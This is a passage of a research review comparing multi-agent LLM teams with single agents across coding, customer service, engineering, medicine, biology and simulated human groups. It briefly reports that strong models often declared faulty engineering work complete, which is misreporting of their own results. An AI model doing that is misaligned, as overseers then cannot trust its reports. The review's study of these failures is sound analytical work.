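The individual comparisons are more convincing. Kim and colleagues checked the rule with eight models on each of the two coding benchmarks. In seven of these sixteen cases, a single agent succeeded at least 45% of the time, and in six of those seven it matched or beat the best of the four teams. A firm would normally have to choose one design in advance, which strengthens the case for a single agent. Centralised teams did worse than a single agent in all seven cases, by an average of 16 percentage points.

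Some of this pattern would appear even if teams worked equally well everywhere. When a single agent is lucky on 20 tasks, its score is too high, and the team looks worse by comparison. When it is unlucky, the team looks better. Yang and Shi show that if β is the true slope between a single agent's success and the gain from a team, the measured slope tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. In the sixteen coding cases, λ is roughly 0.8, so luck alone could produce a slope of −0.2. The measured slope for centralised teams is about −0.43. Luck could therefore explain almost half of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

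Yang and Shi also tested the rule in customer service, which Kim and colleagues had not covered. Agents dealt with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The researchers published their plan in advance and limited each team to about four times the tokens that a single agent typically needed.

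The team did worse than a single agent in all ten of the valid combinations of model and company where the single agent clearly succeeded more than 45% of the time. This fits the rule, but it also fits a simpler one, that a single agent is always better at customer service. The reason may be that customer service is hard to decompose. Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so a coordinator can't divide the work in advance.

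Newer models also seem to gain little from working in teams on some coding tasks. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant.

The direction of the effect has therefore held up better than the formula or the exact threshold. If one agent already does a job well, a team is unlikely to improve the result much and may make it worse. This is to be expected, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves a team at most ten percentage points to gain, and the team still has to coordinate.

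### Where one agent does badly

The other half of the rule, that teams help when a single agent struggles, is much less reliable. A single agent succeeded about a third of the time on Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench. Centralised teams raised the success rate by 80.8% on Finance Agent, left it almost unchanged on BrowseComp-Plus and lowered it by 19% on Terminal-Bench.

The check on the two coding benchmarks seems to contradict this, but it favours the teams because it compares a single agent with the best of four team results. The best team won in all nine cases below 45%. If the single agent and the four teams each had a 25% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, at least one team would still beat the single agent by luck about three times in four. Centralised teams did better than the single agent in five of the nine cases, worse in two and the same in two.

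In customer service, Yang and Shi found only two combinations where a single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%. The team did worse in both, by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a token limit, the team matched the single agent in one case, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens, and still did 10 points worse in the other.

However, their team had a serious flaw. The coordinator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as issued. A correction raised this to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment. The result also depended on which model played the customer. In one combination close to 45%, the team tied with a single agent when GPT-5.2 was the customer and beat it by 10 points when GPT-4.1 was. A better team might therefore have helped in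 the two cases below 45%, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would.

Scientific data analysis looks more promising. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a single GPT-5 agent scored 11 out of 100. Nine of the ten team set-ups beat it, and the best scored 32. The teams did better mainly because they more often produced results realistic enough to be scored, but those results met about the same share of the accuracy targets as the single agent's. The researchers had also optimised the teams with a reward function, so part of the gain may come from that training rather than from having several agents.

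Agents may also need a minimum level of ability to benefit from working together. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* reports that small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, consistently failed to gain from teamwork. A low score with such a model is a reason to try a better model before adding more agents.

A team can help by sharing discoveries as well as by dividing the work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents had no fixed roles and shared discoveries through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzles, communicating agents solved as many tasks as four times their number working separately. In another test, four agents wrote a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best single agent and 2,461 for the best earlier solution.

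This kind of teamwork can succeed even if a task doesn't split into parts, because one agent's breakthrough gives the others a better place to start. But the agents need enough computing power to keep searching and a clear measure of progress to recognise a breakthrough. Park and colleagues found that agents working separately could do better when either was lacking.

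## What happens in fields without automatic tests?

Programmers can measure their progress more easily than almost anyone else, because they can run the program and see whether it works. They also work almost entirely in text, with tools that merge and undo changes and a huge number of public examples to draw on. Findings about coding teams may depend on any of these advantages. Experiments in engineering, medicine and biology give some idea of which ones matter.

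### What makes software unusual

A test can tell an agent within seconds whether its code works. In other fields, finding out may take weeks, as with a laboratory experiment, or years, as with a contract whose weak clause matters only once the parties are in a dispute. Carlini's compiler project relied heavily on quick tests, since the agents found work by picking tests that failed. The coordination gap in CooperBench depends on quick tests much less, because CooperBench ran the deciding tests only after both agents had finished. A similar gap could therefore easily appear in a field that has no tests.

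Version control matters when agents work at the same time. Git compares two versions of a file line by line, combines changes to different lines and can restore any earlier version. It can't merge most images or three-dimensional models, because their files don't consist of readable lines. Giving each agent its own copy worked for Cursor and Carlini only because the agents could combine the copies afterwards. Where that is impossible, letting one agent write at a time is probably safer. Some actions, such as emailing a client or giving a patient medicine, can't be undone with any tool.

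The other two advantages mainly affect how good each agent is. Code is text, which language models handle best, while engineers and radiologists also work with shapes and images. Models have learned from vast amounts of public code, but most hospital records and company designs are private. If agents are weaker in these fields, a team might help more, since teams gain least where a single agent already does well, or it might help less if the agents are too weak to use one another's work.

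### Carrying a design from one program to the next

Researchers can sometimes build automatic tests for a field that lacks them. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for 1,301 engineering tasks in 26 software programs, such as designing machine parts, laying out circuit boards and modelling buildings. Experts wrote the requirements for each task, and AI turned them into a program that opens the agent's files and checks, for example, the dimensions of a part or the connections in a circuit. Such checks work for properties that a computer can measure, but not for others, such as whether people would like living in a building.

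The researchers tested single agents, not teams, on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models, with 44.7 points out of 100. Every model scored lower with a mouse and screen than with typed commands. Opus 5 lost 8 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 19. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with typed commands and 2.0 with a mouse and screen, so a model that does well at coding may be almost useless in a program that needs a mouse.

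Agents did worst on jobs that needed several programs, such as drawing a part in one, testing its strength in another and preparing it for manufacture in a third. They succeeded in only 6 of 168 attempts. Their score on these jobs was 11% of their score on single-program tasks in the same software, compared with 68% when they had to work from engineering drawings. In one failed run, the agent lost a drawing's scale when importing it. In another, it misnamed a column of circuit-board measurements, so the next program could not use the data.

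For four of these jobs, the researchers also tried a version in which agents could choose their own software and were graded only on the final design. Success rose from 0 of 28 attempts to 13 of 28. Gao and colleagues conclude that the handoffs between programs were the main obstacle. They are probably right, but this version also removed the checks on intermediate files, so the agents had fewer ways to fail.

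A team with one specialist agent per program would face the same handoffs, and the agent receiving a file would not have made it. That could make the handoffs less reliable, since agents in CooperBench often misunderstood each other even within a single program. But an agent whose only job is to check each file might notice a missing scale. Such a check could help the strongest models, which mostly failed by declaring faulty work complete. GPT-5.6 Sol ended 87% of its failed runs that way.

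### Splitting the difference

When agents disagree and have no test to run, they can only argue. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied such arguments with three exercises that psychologists use on human groups. In two of them, the team is told it has crash-landed on the Moon or escaped a burning yacht, and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The score is the total distance between the team's ranking and one by experts at NASA or the US Coast Guard. In the third exercise, the team ranks candidates for student president, and the facts known to every member favor the wrong candidate.

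Each team had four agents. In the main version, one of them received the expert information. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

The teams' errors were 56% to 99% larger than those of the expert agent working alone. Identifying the expert to the whole team hardly helped; the errors were still 59% to 82% larger. In one Moon exercise, the expert explained that a heating unit should not move up the list, because the crew was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled the temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

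Suppose an item belongs in 13th place. The expert puts it there, and three teammates put it 5th. If the team compromises on the average, it puts the item 7th, which is six places off. The members' individual errors are 0, 8, 8 and 8 places, which also average six, so the team does no better by compromising than its members do on average alone.

In two of the three exercises, teams did significantly worse the more often their non-experts proposed compromises. Teams also fell further behind the expert as they grew from two agents to eight. But compromise also offered some protection against sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to argue for the worst possible ranking, that agent did little damage.

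These agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024 that may compromise more readily than current ones. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different and mostly stronger models, some as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Questions | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
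| University subjects (MMLU Pro) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than the ideal team in the last column, which always follows whichever member happens to be right. The researchers summarize this as teams doing worse than their best member, even when they know who the expert is. That makes the teams sound worse than they were, because some members are right by luck. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one is right 68% of the time.

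The teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and were clearly behind only in mathematics. The 41.1% shortfall also comes from a team that had not been told which agent was the expert. When teams were told, the largest shortfall was 24%, and they beat the best single model on four benchmarks, so they did make some use of the expert. But in real use, nobody can tell a team in advance which agent will be right about a particular question.

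Discussion also helped somewhat. On the very hard expert questions, a simple majority vote scored 14%, half as much as a team that talked first. Judging by the table, four agents with no way to check their answers seem to do about as well as the best of them would alone, but cost several times as much to run. Coding agents could run the program to see which of them was right. Pappu and colleagues did not compare teams with and without such a check, so their results don't show how much of the loss it would remove.

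### Teams of doctors

Medical diagnosis has no automatic test either, and researchers have tried many teams of "doctor" agents on it. Two studies used the same 302 rare-disease cases but reached different conclusions.

*Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) found that four doctor agents and a supervisor, all built on GPT-4, diagnosed cases more accurately through discussion than a single model did. At a first consultation, the team's most likely diagnosis was correct in 34% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4 alone, according to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*.

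In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Almasoud (2026) ran the cases on the newer GPT-5.1 and found almost no gain. Exact diagnoses earned full marks and close ones earned half.

| Design | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Names one disease | 48.5% |
| Hierarchy | A junior doctor lists three diseases, a senior cuts them to two, and a third doctor chooses | 50.0% |
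| Panel | Three specialists give separate opinions, and a chairman decides | 49.8% |
| Debate | One agent proposes, a critic objects, the proposer replies, and a judge decides | 27.3% |

The hierarchy's lead of 1.5 points amounts to four or five cases out of 302, which could easily be luck. The better model may have removed the need for a team, as the coding results would suggest. But the team designs also differed, and Almasoud's specialists did not communicate with one another. The cases also come from published reports, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-5.1's training data.

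Almasoud's debate failed badly because its critic had to find evidence against every diagnosis, however strong. The correct disease came up at some point in 44% of the debates, but the judge often rejected it. Pappu's agents had the opposite problem and agreed too readily. Both systems chose worse answers over good ones because nobody could check the answers.

Results from other medical studies are also mixed. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared agent teams with single models and with older, specialised software on four kinds of medical task. Teams completed more of the steps in analysing hospital data, but they did not consistently beat a good single model at answering medical questions. The specialised software generally did better than both at interpreting medical images and at predicting deaths and readmissions from patient records, so a hospital that compared only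 agents could miss the best option for those tasks. *From assistance to autonomy* reports that a manager agent with a changing team of specialists was better than a single agent at spotting heart failure, kidney injury and sepsis in 420 hospital notes, although the agents sometimes fell into groupthink.

Written-up cases may also be too easy, because someone has already chosen the right tests and left out irrelevant details. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tests agents without this help. Its 9,302 cases come from real emergency visits for chest pain, and the agent starts with only the information the hospital had on arrival. It must order tests, read the results and decide when it has enough to make a diagnosis. The best agent diagnosed about half the cases correctly, and every model missed between 24% and 45% of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment.

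All of these agents worked alone, so the result doesn't show whether a team would have missed fewer. It does suggest caution about successes on published cases. For example, *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes a simulated panel of physicians that outperformed human generalists in a controlled benchmark.

### A trial with real patients

Few researchers have tested medical agents on patients still waiting for their results. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, a review of the field, found that most evaluations took place in simulations or laboratories and rarely measured safety or patients' health.

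*AI-Based EMG Reporting* (Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues, 2025) describes one exception, a randomised trial at a hospital in Haifa. The 200 patients had come for tests of the electrical activity in their nerves and muscles. For half of them, a physician wrote the report as usual. For the other half, a team of agents wrote a draft, which a physician then corrected. The agents ran on a model of the GPT-4o class, looked things up in a textbook and exchanged messages until they agreed. Three specialists scored each report from 0 to 1 without knowing how it had been written.

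Reports by physicians alone and by physicians with agents both averaged 0.94, while the agents' uncorrected drafts averaged 0.70. Since the physicians were already close to the maximum, the drafts could hardly have improved quality. They might have saved work, but the physicians gave the system only 1.7 out of 5 for reducing their workload and the same for ease of use.

The drafts averaged 205 words, compared with 77 for a physician's own report. They averaged 3.5 recommendations each, of which the physicians' final versions kept 0.5. Yet the agents had correctly told normal from abnormal results in 93 of 100 patients, so they would have looked nearly ready for use on a benchmark that scored only this distinction. METR similarly found that maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

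The trial had no group in which a single agent wrote the draft, so it can't show whether using several agents helped. It also ran at one hospital for one month, with only three physicians writing the reports.

### Ninety-two nanobodies

In biology, a laboratory experiment can take the place of a software test, but it is slow and expensive. The best-known attempt to test an agent team this way is the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and the research institute CZ Biohub described in *Nature* in July 2025. They asked the team of agents to design nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, that would stick to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

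Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes how the team's lead agent chose its colleagues, including an immunologist and a machine-learning specialist, and met with them as a group and individually. Another agent acted as critic. Within a few days, the agents had decided to modify known nanobodies and had set up a series of programs to predict which changes would work. They used these predictions as an automatic test to select 92 designs.

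People then made the proteins. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* that bacteria produced more than 90% of the designs in soluble form, so the changes had rarely ruined the protein. Two of the 92 designs gained the ability to bind to recent variants. The computer predictions were therefore a much better guide to whether a design could be made than to whether it would work as intended. Two promising candidates may still be worth a few days' work, but researchers have not yet established whether they stop the virus or are safe.

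People wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions. But that figure understates their contribution, because they also chose the problem, provided the tools the agents requested and did all the laboratory work.

The evidence that a team was necessary is weaker. According to CZ Biohub's *AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*, the researchers found that agents with different roles did better than one agent alone. Kim, Kwon and colleagues report that groups without specialist roles repeated themselves and often failed to settle on a plan. But the laboratory results come only from the team's designs. To find out what teamwork contributed, the researchers would have to make and test a similar number of designs from a single agent with the same programs.

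### Which coding results hold elsewhere?

The benefit of dividing independent work among agents is the result with the clearest counterpart outside software. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on batches of small clinical jobs, such as finding a research abstract, copying a detail from a discharge note or calculating a dose. Either one agent received the whole batch, or a coordinator sent each job to a separate worker agent. As the batch grew from five jobs to eighty, the team's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%, while the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%.

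The workers never needed to communicate, so this is close to the easiest kind of teamwork. A single agent could probably get much the same benefit by starting afresh for each job. The models were also fairly weak, and some failed on large batches because they never returned an answer in the required format.

In the same experiment, the team used far fewer tokens than the single agent, whereas coding teams usually use more. With GPT-4.1 mini, the single agent used 3.9 million tokens for eighty jobs and the team used 60,000, probably because the single agent reprocessed its growing record of earlier jobs at every step. The team took three times as long as the single agent to finish five jobs, but little more than a third as long to finish eighty.

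The value of a critic also seems to vary between fields. Cognition's reviewing agent finds real bugs, while Almasoud's critic lowered the diagnostic score by more than 40%. The critics had different instructions, which may explain much of the difference. But a programmer can check a reported bug by running the code, and Almasoud's judge had only the two sides' arguments. If that explains the difference, critics should be most useful when someone can test their objections. The Virtual Lab's researchers did find their critic essential, and its duties included catching errors in code.

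Several of the main coding results seem not to have been tested in other fields. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with assigned work were faster than teams that divided it themselves, but nobody appears to have repeated that comparison with a financial report or a building design, for example. Nor has anyone measured how often agents destroy one another's work when they share files that git can't merge.

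The coordination gap would be easier to test, because EngiWorld already has software that checks results and tasks that need several programs. Researchers could give a whole task to one agent, then divide the same task between two agents that each use only some of the programs. They would need to start with easier tasks, because when a single agent succeeds in 6 of 168 attempts, a pair has almost no room to do worse.

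## Do simulated teams behave like human teams?

Some researchers run agent teams to learn about people. If agents behaved enough like employees, a firm could test a new meeting format or a larger team on them first. But agents agree with one another more readily than people do, at least in conversation. Even when a simulated group's overall result is close to a human group's, its members often behave quite differently from the people they represent.

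### How often agents disagree

In *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) ran 32 combinations of team and goal in each of three simulators, for a total of 96 setups. The teams had three, five, seven or nine members, with similar or varied expertise, and one of four kinds of goal: generating ideas, choosing between options, negotiating, or carrying out a plan. For example, one team of seven, including a nurse, a doctor and a musician, had to divide limited funding between health, culture, sport and other projects. In two of the simulators, Sotopia and TinyTroupe, each member is a separate agent. In the third, "Scripted", a single process writes everybody's lines.

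Vijjini and colleagues described the conversations using two schemes that social scientists had developed for human groups. One of them, Bales's Interaction Process Analysis (1950), sorts each utterance into one of twelve categories.

| Kind of utterance | Bales's categories |
|---|---|
| Friendly | Shows solidarity, releases tension (for example with a joke), agrees |
| Contributing to the task | Gives a suggestion, an opinion or information |
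| Asking for help with the task | Asks for a suggestion, an opinion or information |
| Unfriendly | Disagrees, shows tension, shows antagonism |

The second scheme, which Meier, Spada and Rummel published in 2007, covers longer stretches of conversation. A rater reads five to ten turns and notes which of nine features of good collaboration are present, such as pooling information, dividing up the work and keeping track of time.

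In all three simulators, the agents mostly made suggestions, gave information and opinions, or agreed. They rarely disagreed or showed tension or antagonism, and giving them something to negotiate did not change this much. In the Scripted simulator, signs of reaching consensus became more common as teams grew, although a larger group would normally find it harder to agree. (Meier's definition of reaching consensus includes challenging ideas and weighing arguments, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that a team agreed too easily.)

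GPT-4.1 generated all the dialogue, and GPT-5-chat sorted it into categories. Many utterances can fit more than one category. If the nurse says the clinic can't run on a seventh of the budget, she is giving information but also disagreeing with an equal split. Two of the researchers checked 50 of GPT-5-chat's Bales labels and accepted 84.1% on average, though they agreed with each other on only 72.7%. They checked whether the assigned labels were right, which doesn't show how many polite disagreements had been put in other categories. Some of the missing disagreement may therefore be a result of GPT-5-chat's labeling.

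A more serious problem is that the study had no human groups. People in a funding meeting may also spend most of their time making suggestions and sharing information. Two other studies do include a human comparison, and their findings are similar. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) finds significantly fewer terms of disagreement and negation in simulated conversations than in human ones. This finding comes from a word count, so it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

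Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed the discussions of 100 human groups working on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which players decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao built a matching agent group for each human group, started each agent with one participant's pre-discussion answer, and scored the human and agent groups with the same code.

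Between 24% and 57% of human groups reached full agreement, depending on how Shao counted. The figure varies partly because about a fifth of the human participants never posted, while agents almost always did. In a comparison that accounted for this difference, agent groups still reached full agreement more often than human groups, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Agreement among the agents also did not indicate whether their answer was right.

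### Classic experiments without the people

Another approach is to put agents through experiments originally designed for people. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses four such experiments. One is Shape Factory, where members make different shapes cheaply and have to trade to fill their orders. Another is DayTrader, where members can invest for themselves or in a group fund that pays more overall but is shared equally. A third is the Map Task, where one member describes a route that the other has to draw.

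The fourth is the hidden profile, in which each member holds facts that the others need. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know two strengths of candidate A, and each also knows one strength of candidate B that the others don't. Everyone starts out preferring A by two strengths to one. They can discover that B is ahead by three to two only by sharing what they know.

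The table shows the share of final votes that went to the best candidate. Some agents had ordinary instructions, while others also had advice from research on human teamwork, such as keeping track of what their teammates understood.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Ordinary instructions, limited messages | Teamwork advice | Teamwork advice, limited messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
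| Qwen3.6 | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages match what a single group of three voters would produce. If they do come from one such group, a single changed vote moves a score by 33 points. So the table can't be used to rank the models. The discussion records are more informative. According to Chen and colleagues, some agents took the teamwork advice as a reason to be polite, and agreed early instead of asking what the others knew.

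Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the conditions moved the results in the expected directions, but it did not always do so. They report that limiting messages reduced cooperation in DayTrader with all four models, but their results show a drop in only five of the eight combinations of model and instructions. Cooperation was already zero in two of the others, and in the last it rose from 57% to 83%.

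Even a consistent direction of change would not show that simulated teams behave like human teams, because the size of the change could differ. With ordinary instructions, Llama-4 agents went from putting 61% of their investments into the group fund to putting in none. If people under the same limit went from 61% to 55%, a manager who relied on the simulation would expect a collapse but see only a slight drop. Chen and colleagues did not run the same conditions with people, so we don't know how large the human change would be.

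### Rescue missions, number games and dragons

In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people using VirT-Lab, a simulator they built. They ran 20 rescue missions modelled on one that human teams had played in Minecraft. A medic, an engineer and a transporter had to find 35 victims and bring them to a hospital. The agents then rated their own team on six aspects of teamwork, as the people had done. The agents' ratings were lower than the people's on all six, with the largest gaps in coordination and leadership and the smallest in trust.

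This suggests that the simulated teams coordinated less well, but the evidence is thin because the ratings are opinions, not records of what the teams did. The researchers had also modified the survey, converted the human answers from different scales, and given half the agent teams low trust in one another from the start. Agents can also badly misjudge their own teamwork. In one of Chen's nine-member DayTrader groups, GPT-5.5 agents rated their confidence in the group's shared understanding at 0.91 out of 1 while putting 0.6% of their investments into the group fund.

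In another test, Almutairi and colleagues stopped the agents from exchanging messages. The teams still rescued every victim, in an average of 718 steps, compared with 731 when they could exchange messages. Because agents can complete this mission just as well without communicating, it is poorly suited to studying how communication helps a human team.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) gives a clearer comparison, using a much simpler game. Each player submits a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. The agents played with the same targets and group sizes as in 18 human sessions from an earlier experiment.

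Suppose three players' total is 30 below the target. If each player adds 30, the group overshoots by 60, so each has to guess how much the others will change. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of an error, which would leave them 7 below the target. Agent groups corrected about 139%, which would put them about 12 above it. The people's caution slowed them slightly but kept the total steady, while the agents tended to swing back and forth around the target.

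Unlike most agent groups, people also improved from one game to the next. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game when they knew the size of the error, which left fewer people adjusting at once. No agent did this. Yet the scores were sometimes close. In groups of four to seven with the same information, people needed an average of 8.7 rounds and DeepSeek-V3 agents needed 8.1, so the agents would have seemed a good substitute to anyone who looked only at the number of rounds.

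Studies differ on whether human or agent groups are more creative. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* draws on 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons, in which players make up a story together. The researchers had agents replay seven of the games with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. By measures calculated from the text, the agent groups were more cohesive but less creative than the human groups. The sample is small, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

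*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports the opposite result. The tasks and measures differ, so the two results could both be right. But the study also found that creativity was associated with different conversation patterns in agent and human teams. Agent teams did best when they covered a wide range of ideas by a short route, while in human teams the strongest predictor was the coherence of the discussion. Copying the style of the best agent discussions might therefore not help a human team at all.

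### The same total from different individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the resemblance extends from groups to individuals. It used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which about 600 people at a time played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, players chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors earned nothing.

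The researchers tried nine models on one version of the game and kept a version of Llama 4, whose results were closest to the human ones. Cooperation among its agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among people. The table shows how often the average player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
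| Uneven network, where some players have many more neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled every round | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled every round | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The agents' averages are fairly close to the people's, though the researchers had picked the model because it was close. Individual behavior matches much less well. In three of the four networks, the people varied more than twice as much as the agents. Some people cooperated nearly always and others hardly ever, while most agents stayed near the average.

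Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the agents with a crude baseline of random players who all cooperate with the same probability. They measured how far individual cooperation rates would have to shift, on average, to reproduce the human distribution. On the fixed uneven network, the shift was 9.1 percentage points for the agents and 7.4 for the random players. The random players had an advantage, since the researchers set their probability to the human average. But a simulation captures little about individuals if it matches the human distribution less closely than random players do.

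The agents also followed different decision rules from people. A person's choice depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on what that person had done in the last round. Agents often responded more sharply to their neighbours, and on the fixed grid, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people who had just defected. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of the results closer to the human results but did not correct these decision rules.

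In three of the four networks, the agents cooperated less than the people did. In DayTrader, too, most agents with ordinary instructions put little or nothing into the group fund. In one failed run, the agents discussed the choice, confirmed to one another that they all preferred to invest for themselves, and did so. Agents' conversations contain little disagreement, but this does not mean that agents are more cooperative than people, because a group can agree on a plan that leaves everyone worse off.

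### A year in a simulated company

In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a software company over a full year. Its 15 agents were a boss, managers and workers in three departments. They broke the annual plan into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, carried out the tasks and stored the results for later use. Another language model wrote a checklist for each plan, and the researchers used summaries of the work to estimate how much of each checklist the company had completed. With the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the company completed 82% of its monthly checklist items on time and 93% eventually.

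These figures show that the simulation stayed coherent, which is an achievement over such a long run. Zhu and colleagues had no records from a real company to compare it with, so the figures don't show that it was realistic. Instead, they judged the division of work against what experts thought each role in the fictional company should do. When they introduced a new government policy, the agents did more compliance work, which is plausible, but a real firm might first have had to settle who was responsible for it.

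Real companies also lose staff, abandon plans and fight over budgets. A more realistic simulation might therefore complete fewer of its plans, and raising the completion rate would make it less like a company.

### A correction factor with errors behind it

If agents differed from people in a consistent way, researchers could correct for it. The 2026 preprint *Simulating Team Psychological Safety with Large Language Models* offers such a correction. Psychological safety is the shared belief that team members can speak up or admit mistakes without suffering for it. In the experiment, a leader either invited or discouraged questions, and the company treated mistakes either as lessons or as grounds for blame. The preprint describes 5,280 simulated teams and 247 human teams.

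In the preprint, an inviting leader raised psychological safety by 2.21 standard deviations among agents and 1.58 among people. Both main effects were about 1.4 times as large in the simulation, so the preprint recommends multiplying simulated main effects by about 0.70 to estimate human ones.

That would be very useful if the numbers behind it were sound, but several of them can't be right.

- The stated design has 5 models, 2 kinds of leader, 2 company cultures, 3 scenarios and 44 team compositions. Multiplied together, these make 2,640 teams, half the number reported.
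- The text reports a highly significant result that the leader matters more to agents in a blaming company. In the average scores, an inviting leader adds exactly 2.18 points in both kinds of company (from 2.54 to 4.72 and from 3.88 to 6.06).
- Eight checks covered changes that should have had no effect. One of them, telling teams that someone would evaluate their performance, had a clear effect. The preprint revises the prediction afterwards and counts the check as passed.

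The ethics approval also has a placeholder where its protocol number should be. Neither the match with human teams nor the factor of 0.70 is worth relying on until someone has checked the underlying data.

The design would be a problem even if the numbers were sound. The agents read that their company has little tolerance for mistakes, and later answer a survey question about whether their team holds mistakes against people. An agent can give the expected answer by repeating what it read, regardless of what happened in the discussion. People read the same description, but they also experience a meeting in which the leader interrupts them.

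### Testing a remedy for conflict

Suppose a firm wants to know whether appointing a mediator would reduce disputes. If 40 of every 100 meetings in its human teams end in a serious dispute and a mediator would halve this to 20, about 80 meetings with a mediator and 80 without would usually be enough to detect the difference. If only 2 in 100 simulated meetings end in a serious dispute, detecting a drop to 1 would take about 2,300 meetings of each kind.

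A researcher could easily simulate enough meetings to produce a few disputes, but those disputes might still be unlike human ones. If the agents give in as soon as anyone proposes a compromise, almost any mediator will seem to work. The results would then support a remedy that had never been tested on stubborn people.

Researchers can order agents to disagree, as Almasoud did with the critic in the medical debates, but the researcher then decides how much conflict there will be and who starts it. Such a simulation therefore can't show whether a larger team or a tighter deadline would cause more arguments, though it might help to compare ways of handling a particular argument.

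Giving the agents different personalities doesn't seem to be enough to make simulated teams behave like human ones either. Vijjini and colleagues found no significant difference between teams with similar and varied expertise, and simple character descriptions did not make the simulated Dungeons & Dragons players more like the human players. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues got consistent results with three different personas. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) assigned agents an age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, which changed the accuracy of teams without a leader by an average of 1.35 percentage points on quiz-like questions. A model assigned the role of lawyer still has all the information that the model assigned the role of engineer has, and it has no client or budget to defend.

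### When a matching total is enough

A simulation doesn't always need realistic individuals to forecast what a group will do, just as an insurer can estimate how many drivers will have an accident next year without knowing why any one of them will. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that group-level agreement with human behavior may be informative if the aim is to forecast a limited outcome under conditions close to those already tested.

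In their own results, for example, the shape of the network made little difference to cooperation in either the human experiment or the simulation, although theorists had expected people to cooperate more in uneven networks than on a regular grid. Someone who had used the simulation only to find out whether the shape mattered would have got the right answer, even though the individual agents were wrong in several ways.

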